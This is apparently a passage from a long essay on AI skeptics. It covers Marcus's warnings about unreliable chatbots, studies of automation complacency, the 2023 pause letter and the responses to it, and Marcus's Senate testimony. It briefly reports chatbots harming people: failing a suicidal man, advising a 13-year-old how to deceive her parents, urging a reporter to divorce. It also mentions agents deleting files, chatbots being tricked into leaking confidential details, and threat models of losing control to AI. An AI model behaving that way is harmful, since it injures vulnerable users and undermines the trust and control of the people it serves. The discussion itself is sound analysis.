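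The chatbot was in a position to fail the man as a counsellor because it was a good enough companion to keep him talking for six weeks. A clumsy program probably would not have done that. One reader of Marcus's essay asked how this differed from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which allegedly set off a wave of suicides after 1774. One difference is that a novel can't react to its reader, whereas the chatbot received plain signs of danger and could have responded to them. Marcus expected misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs to do more damage overall than bad medical and psychiatric advice. He returned to the subject in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, after reports of several more deaths.

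The last route is through other software connected to an LLM, which treats some of the model's output as commands and carries them out. Unlike a false sentence in a chat window, a wrong command can take effect at once, without anyone having to believe it. Marcus told the senators about the plug-ins OpenAI had released for ChatGPT soon after GPT-4. Developers had quickly gone on to build AutoGPT, an early AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions), which had direct access to the internet and could write code. The same reasoning applies to a system that controls a train or a power grid.

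To cause this kind of harm, an agent usually has to make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong files. But it must also be fairly competent, or it would get stuck before it did much, and nobody would connect it to anything important. An agent could also do damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal very effectively. One question about the agent incidents of 2026 is which of these was happening.

### Why a lower error rate may not be enough

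AI developers can answer much of this criticism by making their systems more accurate. Marcus's reply depends on how many people use them. In PBS News Hour's *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed* (2023), he said that ChatGPT's technology was not very different from that of a couple of years earlier, but that many more people were using it. He was content to treat a system with 1,000 users as a research project, but not one with 100 million.

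He did not write the argument as a formula, but it amounts to this:

*expected serious harms = uses × error rate × share acted on unchecked × share with serious results*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and 2 percent of them, or 2 million, are wrong. If people act on 5 percent of those wrong answers without checking, they act on 100,000 mistakes a day. If 0.1 percent of those mistakes cause serious harm, there are 100 serious harms a day.

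Now suppose engineers cut the error rate tenfold, to 0.2 percent, while use grows twentyfold, to 2 billion answers a day. The system then gives 4 million wrong answers a day. People act on 200,000 of them, and 200 have serious results, twice as many as before. If the other two shares stay the same, the number of serious harms falls only when the error rate falls by a larger factor than use grows.

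The calculation leaves out the benefits. The number of correct answers has grown from 98 million to almost 2 billion, and some of those will have prevented harm. Some people who received a wrong answer would have found a worse one elsewhere. So the example shows that total harm can rise while a system improves, but it doesn't show that the system does more harm than good. At the hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the benefits of its tools so far vastly outweighed the risks, while Marcus said that nobody knew yet whether they did.

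The formula also covers only part of Marcus's warning. It applies to false answers, bad advice and faulty commands. With an agent, the share acted on unchecked is close to 100 percent unless a person has to approve each step. The formula does not apply to propaganda, where the error rate hardly matters. It also gives no estimate of a single disaster such as a nuclear war, because it counts many separate accidents.

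### Do people check less as systems improve?

The example kept the share acted on unchecked at 5 percent, but that share may grow as a system improves, because people have less reason to watch a machine they can rely on nearly all the time. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with pilots and other operators of automatic equipment. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring the tendency, cites earlier research that found complacency more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, though they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

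Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on AI advice. He hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of mathematical skill, so he knew the right answer for each one. One group of recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right almost always, about 85 percent of the time, and about 75 percent of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus for correct decisions. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each, and the last 32 counted.

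Recruiters followed the 85 percent AI on 74 percent of the applications and the 75 percent AI on 53 percent. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85 percent AI spent no longer, while those with the 75 percent AI spent about 10 seconds more.

These numbers suggest that reduced checking can cancel much of an improvement in accuracy. The 75 percent AI gave bad advice on 25 applications in 100 and the better one on 15, a fall of two-fifths. If recruiters followed bad advice as often as good, they accepted about 13 pieces of bad advice per 100 applications from the worse AI and about 11 from the better one, a fall of only a sixth. These figures are rough, because recruiters may have been better at spotting bad advice than this assumes.

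The evidence on the quality of the recruiters' decisions is weaker. They were right about whom to interview about 75 percent of the time with the worse AI and about 74 percent with the better one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also took account of each recruiter's confidence, but it was still at the edge of statistical significance. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute, nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one.

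Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed its advice. They rejected its advice on 26 percent of applications, although only 15 percent of it was wrong, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI than with a worse one, but it does not show that they would have done better by trusting the better AI less.

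Newer experiments show more directly that a chatbot's wrong answers can mislead people. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test on which the obvious answer is usually wrong, and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

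The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work.

This evidence does not show how people treat a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit they did not know something, even when they were paid for accuracy. But the researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, and they acknowledge that the effect might differ with an AI that is usually right. The older research on automation suggests that people would check such an AI less, but most of it was on people watching machines, not asking a chatbot questions.

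### Do users and markets solve the problem?

The main objection to Marcus's warning is that people learn what a tool is bad at, and that a company whose product keeps hurting its customers will lose them. Altman made the first point at the Senate hearing, saying that users were fairly sophisticated and understood that they had to verify what a model told them. When Photoshop was new, altered pictures fooled people until they learned that a picture might be altered.

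Some research supports him. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes "algorithm aversion", the finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect machine is. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who rejected so much good advice, fit that description. If people generally behave this way, the share of output they act on unchecked could fall after a few well-known errors.

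But people can only learn from mistakes they notice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20 to 42 percent. That is a large improvement, but these participants still accepted more than half of the faulty advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug or a contract gets no such feedback and may discover a mistake months later or never. Altman conceded part of this when he told the senators he was worried that users would apply less of their own judgment as the models got better.

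Marcus's December essay contains some evidence that markets and institutions respond to unreliable systems. Meta released an LLM called Galactica in November 2022 and withdrew it three days later, after reports that it could generate political and scientific misinformation. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's release. But Marcus told the Senate that competition between search engines had pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products and give safety less weight.

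The market gives companies more reason to prevent harm when the harm can be traced to them. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay of that name by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts aviation and self-driving cars with social media. After a crash, it is usually possible to establish what went wrong and who is liable, so manufacturers have a strong reason to prevent crashes. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, so companies have less reason to prevent it.

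By that test, the objection is strongest for warnings about agents. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company is the paying customer and can usually find out what happened. The objection is weaker for false answers and bad advice, because the user may never discover the error and, as Marcus said of the Belgian case, the cause of a death is hard to prove. It is weakest for propaganda and fraud, where the customer gets what he paid for and the victims are other people.

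## Why did some skeptics sign the 2023 pause letter and others refuse?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. Marcus, who doubted that users and markets would correct unreliable AI in time, signed it, as did Ernest Davis and Grady Booch. Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun did not, and several of the best-known critics of LLMs attacked the letter.

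### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and the letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue, and the letter proposed that more of it focus on making existing systems accurate and trustworthy.

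The pause letter gave its reasons as a series of questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels "with propaganda and untruth"? Should we automate all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization? ChatGPT could already produce untruth in quantity, but nobody had a machine that could take control of civilization, so the letter combined a worry about existing, unreliable systems with one about future, very capable ones. Its first footnote also combines the two, citing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

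A six-month pause in training would have done much more to address the risk of losing control of future models than the unreliability of existing ones. People can't lose control of a model that hasn't been trained, but ChatGPT was already in wide use and would have kept hallucinating during the pause. Someone mainly worried about ChatGPT had to hope for indirect benefits, such as time for regulators to catch up.

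### The skeptics who signed

In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus called the letter imperfect but defended signing it. He still thought LLMs were unreliable, a very poor basis for factual accuracy, and not close to AGI. But he wrote that they could "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were spreading them so widely and so fast, with so little regulation. He called this danger "mediocre AI risk." He added that many signatories were at least as worried about short-term risk as long-term risk.

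Many critics had attacked the institute and its links to Elon Musk, whose foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021. Marcus asked them to judge the letter by its text. He said that most signatories had nothing to do with the institute, and that the real news was that people who were not natural allies had agreed. He and Yoshua Bengio had both signed, though they had argued heatedly in a public debate in 2019. But he conceded that complaints about the letter's hype were legitimate.

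His defence gives better reasons for companies to slow down than for them to stop training. He described the pause as a halt to "one very specific project", the next generation of very large models. But a pause in training would not change how many people use existing models or what they connect them to. His best answer was that most of the critics had proposed no alternative, and that doing nothing was the most foolish option. That is a reason to support almost any measure that attracts attention, as the letter did. His tweet promoting it had more than five million views. But one reader told him that his point about brittle systems had got lost because he was now associated with people who talked about AGI.

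The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named Davis among the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. In 2014, Davis had accepted limits on research in a distant future, but the 2023 pause would have affected the largest laboratories immediately. GPT-4 may have persuaded him, or he may have signed because of misuse, which had always worried him more, but his signature alone doesn't show which.

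Booch's signature is more surprising, because in 2016 he had called the fear of superintelligence a distraction, and much of the letter was about superintelligence. The institute's list gives his titles, including IBM Fellow, but no comment from him. He may have signed because of the letter's questions about propaganda and jobs, or he may have changed his mind about takeover risk.

Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, did not sign. He asked how people who had ridiculed GPT could now fear it, why the signatories had chosen six months, and how they would know when it was safe to resume. A friend in academic AI, long skeptical of AI doom, had given him a modest reason for the six months. Researchers had written papers about ChatGPT's safety problems, and GPT-4 had made those papers obsolete within a few months. They were now writing about GPT-4 and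 did not want that work to become obsolete too. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough time to get papers into conferences. But the friend had a serious point, because if outsiders are always testing the previous model, they don't know how the current one fails.

The letter called for systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" before training resumed. This condition was harder for a skeptic like Marcus than for most people, because he thought that unreliability was inherent in LLMs. On his view, no larger LLM was likely to meet it after six months or six years. Yet he also stressed that the letter did not call for a permanent ban.

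### What early signatories told two students

Marcus's claim that many signatories cared about short-term risk has some independent support. In *Why They're Worried*, a course project by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in conversation and the others in writing.

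These signatories all thought that AI development was moving too fast, but almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but he valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons were wrong, but he expected the letter's famous signatories to influence the public. Others hoped to push regulators into acting, or to give companies an excuse to be careful, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

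Their worries were mostly similar to those of Marcus and Davis. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of systems that their makers do not understand "bad engineering", and asked people to imagine the railways adopting the motto "move fast and break things". Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a method of training by reward), said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. A few were mainly concerned about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

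The interviews show that some people signed for reasons the institute did not share, but not how common this was. Only about a quarter of the people the students contacted took part. Critics had mocked the signatories for believing in science fiction, and those who did not believe in it may have been the most eager to explain themselves. The students reported that most interviewees did not expect an apocalypse, but their questionnaire did not ask people to rate the risk of extinction. It asked, for example, whether AGI was likely within a lifetime and whether misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use. Marcus, Davis and Booch are not among the interviewees the students thanked by name. The paper was not peer reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it represented them.

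The signatories were right not to expect a pause. When the institute published another open statement in October 2025, this time about superintelligence, The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* noted that the 2023 letter had made headlines but had not slowed the industry at all.

### The extinction statement

A second appeal soon offered a better test of Marcus's reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on May 30 that leading scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement did not mention propaganda or hallucination, and it did not ask the companies to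 stop doing anything.

The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Marcus did not sign. He gave the newspaper no explicit reason, but said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He worried more that people were building systems they could not control well. For example, he said, someone might use AI to manipulate the markets, and Americans might wrongly blame Russia and start an escalation that ends in nuclear war. He also wondered why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on the technology.

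His two decisions fit his own account well. In March he signed a letter about both unreliable and uncontrollable AI, and in May he declined to sign a statement only about extinction. If takeover risk had been his main reason for signing in March, the shorter statement should have suited him better. But the two decisions also show how much his views differed from those of the pause letter's drafters. The letter he signed included the question of whether we should develop minds that might replace us, and ten weeks later he described such dangers as possibly "overblown".

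### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The most pointed refusal came from people whose work the letter cited in its support. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Margaret Mitchell once led ethical AI research at Google and is a different person from Melanie Mitchell, who also took part in this debate. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings likely words together without understanding what they mean. The paper criticized the environmental impact of large language models, the biases they absorb from their training text, and people's readiness to see meaning in fluent output.

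"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published in March 2021, about 20 months before ChatGPT and before the public recognized the dangers of LLMs. It treated a program's lack of understanding as a hazard rather than a reason for reassurance.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied to the letter on March 31. It argued that the harms of AI are already real and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems, and it urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the statement's list of present dangers: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce systems of oppression and damage the supply of information, and power collects in a few hands. The statement supported some of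 the letter's proposals but said that the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell also objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

*I also urge you to read this just-published message* (Axbom, 2023) reposts the part of the statement most relevant to Marcus. That passage argues that phrases like "powerful digital minds" make people think there is a sentient being behind the text, so they trust ChatGPT's output uncritically and blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. If that is right, the letter worsened a problem Marcus himself worried about, because it encouraged the misplaced trust that lets hallucinations cause harm.

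But how readers respond to such language is an empirical question, and a warning that nobody can control a machine might just as easily make them wary of it. Each side could be right about its own concern, since Marcus was counting on the attention the letter brought, while Bender and Gebru were looking at what people would learn from it about LLMs.

Their description of minds with "human-competitive intelligence" as imagined has aged badly, because AI systems now match or beat experts at many tasks in programming and mathematics. But the present harms they listed did not depend on AI staying weak, since a company can exploit workers to build a very capable system.

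Bender still treats talk of extinction as hype. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna pointed instead to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They extended their case against the industry's claims in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*.

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also argued in the journal First Monday that researchers should build systems for defined tasks and stop trying to build AGI. They reasoned that engineers can test whether a system is safe for a specific purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no specific conditions under which to test it. Davis had recommended ordinary engineering safeguards for a similar reason, but Gebru goes further and treats generality itself as the fault.

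### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

Before ChatGPT, Arvind Narayanan had also warned about AI that does not work. In a 2019 talk, he used the term "snake oil" for software that supposedly predicts things like how well a job applicant will perform. Within days of the pause letter, he and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student at Princeton, published a response in AI Snake Oil, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, the effect on work, and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but said the letter's drafters had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored the one that was already hurting people.

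They doubted that LLMs would cause a flood of propaganda, because the hard part of spreading a false story is getting it in front of people. Capable open models had been available for some time, and no prominent propaganda campaign had used them. They worried more about honest people relying too much on a tool. The technology site CNET, for example, had used software to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. They also expected LLMs to give companies more power over workers, though not to make all jobs obsolete. They mentioned artists who were not paid for the pictures used to train image generators, and people who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT.

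On safety, they worried more about ordinary security flaws than about an AI takeover. Users had already tricked nearly every released chatbot into revealing confidential details. An attacker who did the same to a personal assistant connected to other software could steal data or shut systems down, even with existing models. Marcus had made almost the same point about access. He disagreed with them mainly about the remedy and about propaganda, which worried him more than them.

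Narayanan and Kapoor compared the pause to how governments contain nuclear weapons, and thought containment could not work for technology so cheap. A compressed model in GPT-3's class already ran on a 2020 laptop. They wanted regulators to treat AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

The letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. Only a few companies could train those, and a government can monitor a few companies, so the objection that anyone with a laptop could evade the pause is weaker than it seems. The skeptics who refused to sign had a better objection, which was that a pause does nothing about the models companies have already released. Those were the models that worried Marcus.

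Neither of them claimed that long-term risk was absurd. Techdirt quotes Narayanan calling the letter's questions about nonhuman minds "ridiculous", but it also quotes a tweet in which he called them valid long-term concerns that people kept using to divert attention from present harm. When the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it.

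Narayanan and Kapoor gave their general view in the April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) quotes their explanation that they did not mean to understate AI's impact. They also considered electricity a normal technology. They were rejecting the tendency of both utopian and dystopian forecasts to treat AI as something like a separate species.

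"AI as Normal Technology" distinguished what AI can do from how people use it. Laboratories may improve their models quickly, but a hospital or a bank needs years to change its procedures, and it has reason to be careful where mistakes do serious harm. The paper therefore predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. It also distinguished a system's capability from its power to change the world around it, and argued that people could limit that power even as capability grew. It described catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as the most speculative of the major risks. It favored policies that help society absorb shocks, and opposed restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies.

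Their forecast was about adoption, so the rapid progress of AI since then does not refute it. Their confidence depends on people deciding how much power a system gets, so evidence that AI systems regularly obtain access nobody meant to give them would be a much more serious problem for their view.

### Mitchell and LeCun in the Munk debate

LeCun's name appeared on the pause letter for a while because somebody had forged his signature. He said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning one that could end civilization or damage it beyond recovery. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued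 for it.

The Hub (2023) interviewed all four beforehand. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem," like making turbojets safe. Nobody could have made a jet engine safe in 1930, he said, because nobody had built one, and likewise nobody had yet invented the kind of system that would reach human-level intelligence. He expected people to start with machines much less intelligent than themselves, test them in isolation, and improve them step by step. He repeated his argument from 2019 that such machines would have no urge to dominate. If they turned out to be dangerous, he said, people would stop building them, as they had stopped work on nuclear-powered cars. He also said that criminals would have AI, but that the people defending against them would have more of it.

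LeCun called existing LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and expected more controllable systems to replace them within five years. That makes it harder to accept his reassurance that there was no incentive to build dangerous machines, since companies had already given a hundred million people access to a kind of system he considered unsafe. His forecast runs until mid-2028, but so far it looks poor. LLMs and their direct descendants still lead the field, and they now do much of the reasoning and planning that he said was missing.

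Mitchell gave different reasons. She said that AI systems had no desires or agency of their own, and that much of what people know about the world is not in the text LLMs learn from. She thought AI might amplify disinformation and bias, and perhaps disrupt economies, but she did not consider any of that existential. The only existential scenario she found plausible was a malicious person using AI, and even that person would have to get through the many layers of institutions and technology that make society resilient.

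Mitchell also corrected the captcha story that Marcus had used. She found that a person had guided GPT-4 with prompts, suggested hiring a worker online and typed everything in. GPT-4 could not use the web. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a model could get past a barrier on its own. But her argument about agency concerned the systems of 2023. Agents now carry out long tasks without a person typing each step, so her case relies more on society's resilience than it did then.

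LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the motion but disagreed with each other about a good deal. Von Wendt (2023) compared the speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (existential risk) and admitted that he was heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and trusted people to make it safe, while Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. If she was wrong about the timing, she would need another reason, such as LeCun's, to remain reassured.

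The proponents did not argue that GPT-4 was about to seize power. Bengio told The Hub that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. He had changed his mind about the future because larger models had improved so much without any new scientific idea, and he thought even 20 years might be too short to prepare. Tegmark thought people could lose control without AI rebelling, because companies and armies that let AI make their decisions would defeat those that did not. Mitchell replied that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough for that in the near future.

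Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email, and the result was 64 to 36. Munk Debates (2023) described this as 3 percent of the audience changing their opinions, but that is only the net change, and many more people could have switched in both directions. Differences in who answered the email could also explain such a small change.

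Neither speaker has changed sides since. LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity's survival was "complete B.S." In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to build AI systems that learn how the physical world works. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and Mitchell discussed what happened when Mitchell asked ChatGPT for a picture of a room with no elephant in it. It produced a picture with an elephant and text saying there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot passed the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. Newer systems can inspect the pictures they make, so this failure is weak evidence about the limits of AI today.

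The table sets each person's position before 2022 beside their response to the letter and their most recent stated view.

| Person | View before 2022 | Pause letter | Latest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | By 2019, robot takeover an unlikely distraction; people trust unreliable AI too much | Signed | Reckless use of AI could cause deaths; wants more regulation (2026) |
| Ernest Davis | Autonomous AI very unlikely to become a major problem; serious misuse fairly likely | Signed | Unclear |
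| Grady Booch | Fear of superintelligence distracts from social problems | Signed | Unclear |
| Melanie Mitchell | Superintelligence many decades away or more; brittle AI already too widely trusted | Did not sign | AI not an existential threat (2023); still warns against hype |
| Yann LeCun | Machines will have no urge to dominate | Did not sign; someone forged his name | Existential risk is nonsense (2024); LLMs will not reach general intelligence (2025) |
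| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Narayanan warned of AI products that do not work | Opposed | AI is a normal technology; society should build resilience (2025) |
| Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru | LLMs harmful because of bias, cost and misplaced trust | Opposed | Bender: AI claims are hype (2025). Gebru: build testable systems for defined tasks, not AGI (2024) |

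## What did they ask governments to do?

On May 16, 2023, eight weeks after the date on the pause letter, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Marcus alongside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The hearing gave Marcus a chance to tell lawmakers what he wanted instead of a pause.

### The Senate hearing

The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording of a clone of his voice. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his speeches had spoken them. For a similar demonstration, Marcus had opened his written testimony with a false news story that a machine had written, but he left it out of the spoken statement printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

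He told the senators that outsiders would use machine-written lies to affect elections and insiders would use them to manipulate markets. He said chatbots might also shift their users' opinions without anyone intending it, and people outside OpenAI couldn't study how because the company had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on. One chatbot, already available to millions of children, had advised a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man.

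Marcus blamed a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, wide deployment, weak regulation and unreliable technology. Regulators can't make LLMs reliable just by requiring it, so most of his proposals dealt with the companies and their deployment of the technology.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to Hendrix's transcript, Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, an agency that could recall products, and money for research into trustworthy AI. He gave details four weeks later in his written answers, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023).

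### Review before wide release

Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company tests a new medicine in stages, usually starting with a few dozen people and growing to several thousand, and can't sell it until the agency accepts that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease. Marcus wanted AI companies to submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. Outside experts would judge it and could demand more data or further safeguards. A small release for research would need little more than registration.

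The review was meant to stop companies from rushing out products and leaving them on the market after problems emerged. Marcus told the senators that one such case had changed his career. In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot, Sydney, advised a New York Times reporter to get a divorce. Meta had withdrawn Galactica when it ran into trouble, and Marcus expected Microsoft to do the same with Sydney. When it didn't, he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy.

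Marcus wanted the number of users to trigger a full review. He said a company might release a system to a million or ten million people, but should not reach 100 million without outside scrutiny. Such a limit could reduce harm. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 200,000. A trial with 3,000 people would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of including anyone harmed. A release to a million people would harm about five, and a release to 100 million about 500. A company that stopped at a million could find the fault after a few cases, provided someone connected them with the product.

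The same threshold does little to prevent propaganda, because a propagandist needs only one account and would have it at the first stage. It also doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Altman's proposal suits those dangers better. He suggested requiring a licence for any model above a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents or copy itself out of its maker's control.

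The comparison with medicines has limits. The FDA approves a drug for a stated purpose and can weigh its risks against that purpose, but a chatbot has no single purpose. Gebru and Torres later raised this objection to general-purpose systems as a class. A drug's chemistry also stays the same for decades, while companies often revise their models and customers connect them to new tools, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review. Aviation authorities have procedures for changes to approved aircraft designs, but an airliner, unlike a chatbot, has a single purpose.

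Marcus suggested that the regulator have separate directors for different forms of AI, such as chatbots and driverless cars, or for different risks, such as cybercrime and market manipulation. Such a regulator could test a general-purpose model against each known danger, but it would miss dangers nobody had thought of.

### An agency that could recall products

Marcus wanted an agency that could monitor and audit AI systems after their release and order them off the market. He said existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with parts of the problem, but the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and so much to keep up with.

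Aviation has long worked this way. Investigators study crashes, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. But American regulators had certified the MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

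A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers is easier to recall than a drug, because the company can switch it off. A recall achieves much less once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves. The chatbot that the Belgian man talked to before his death ran on a model that anyone could download for free.

Marcus also wanted independent scientists to have access to models, and companies to disclose their training data. This would help an agency check a company's claims. If test questions also appear in the training data, a model may have memorised the answers, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it will handle something new.

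Marcus and Altman also both wanted an international body. Marcus argued that companies would welcome one, because training a different model for each of 190 countries would be very expensive. He had in mind an AI safety version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A laboratory could help make AI safer but could not stop a government or company from building something dangerous. When asked how a world body would get its authority, Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade.

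### Watermarks, copyright and research money

In his written answers, Marcus also asked for mandatory licensing and watermarking of AI systems. A watermark is a signal in a system's output that identifies where the output came from, which helps trace harm. He wanted companies to be held responsible for harms they cause indirectly, such as when somebody uses their tools to mass-produce misinformation. These measures target propaganda and fraud, which market pressure does little to prevent. But serious propagandists can run a downloaded model and remove the watermark.

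Marcus was stricter on copyright. He wanted companies to get permission before training on protected work. After a transition of perhaps three years, any system that could not identify the sources of its output and pay their creators would lose legal access to copyrighted material. Generative AI could not do this in 2023, as Marcus acknowledged, so the rule would have forced companies to redesign their systems or train them on much less material.

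Research funding was the only proposal aimed at unreliability itself. Marcus told Senator Mazie Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understands the full meaning of harm. Instead, developers gathered examples of harmful requests, and the system checked whether a new request resembled them. Marcus wanted public funding for AI that could reason about human values, and he thought generative AI was a poor basis for it. Companies have since used the technology he distrusted to do some of what he asked for, by training LLMs to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

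### Would licensing protect the big companies?

When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. He said rules might look like action but do nothing except keep out small companies that couldn't afford to comply. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said industry had usually captured American agencies over the previous hundred years.

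It was natural to be suspicious when Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for licences. He replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that start-ups and open-source projects should have room to work. Marcus's threshold would also give small firms some protection, since a newcomer could serve millions of people without a full review. But a rival that grew as fast as ChatGPT had would soon have to stop and wait for approval while established competitors kept selling.

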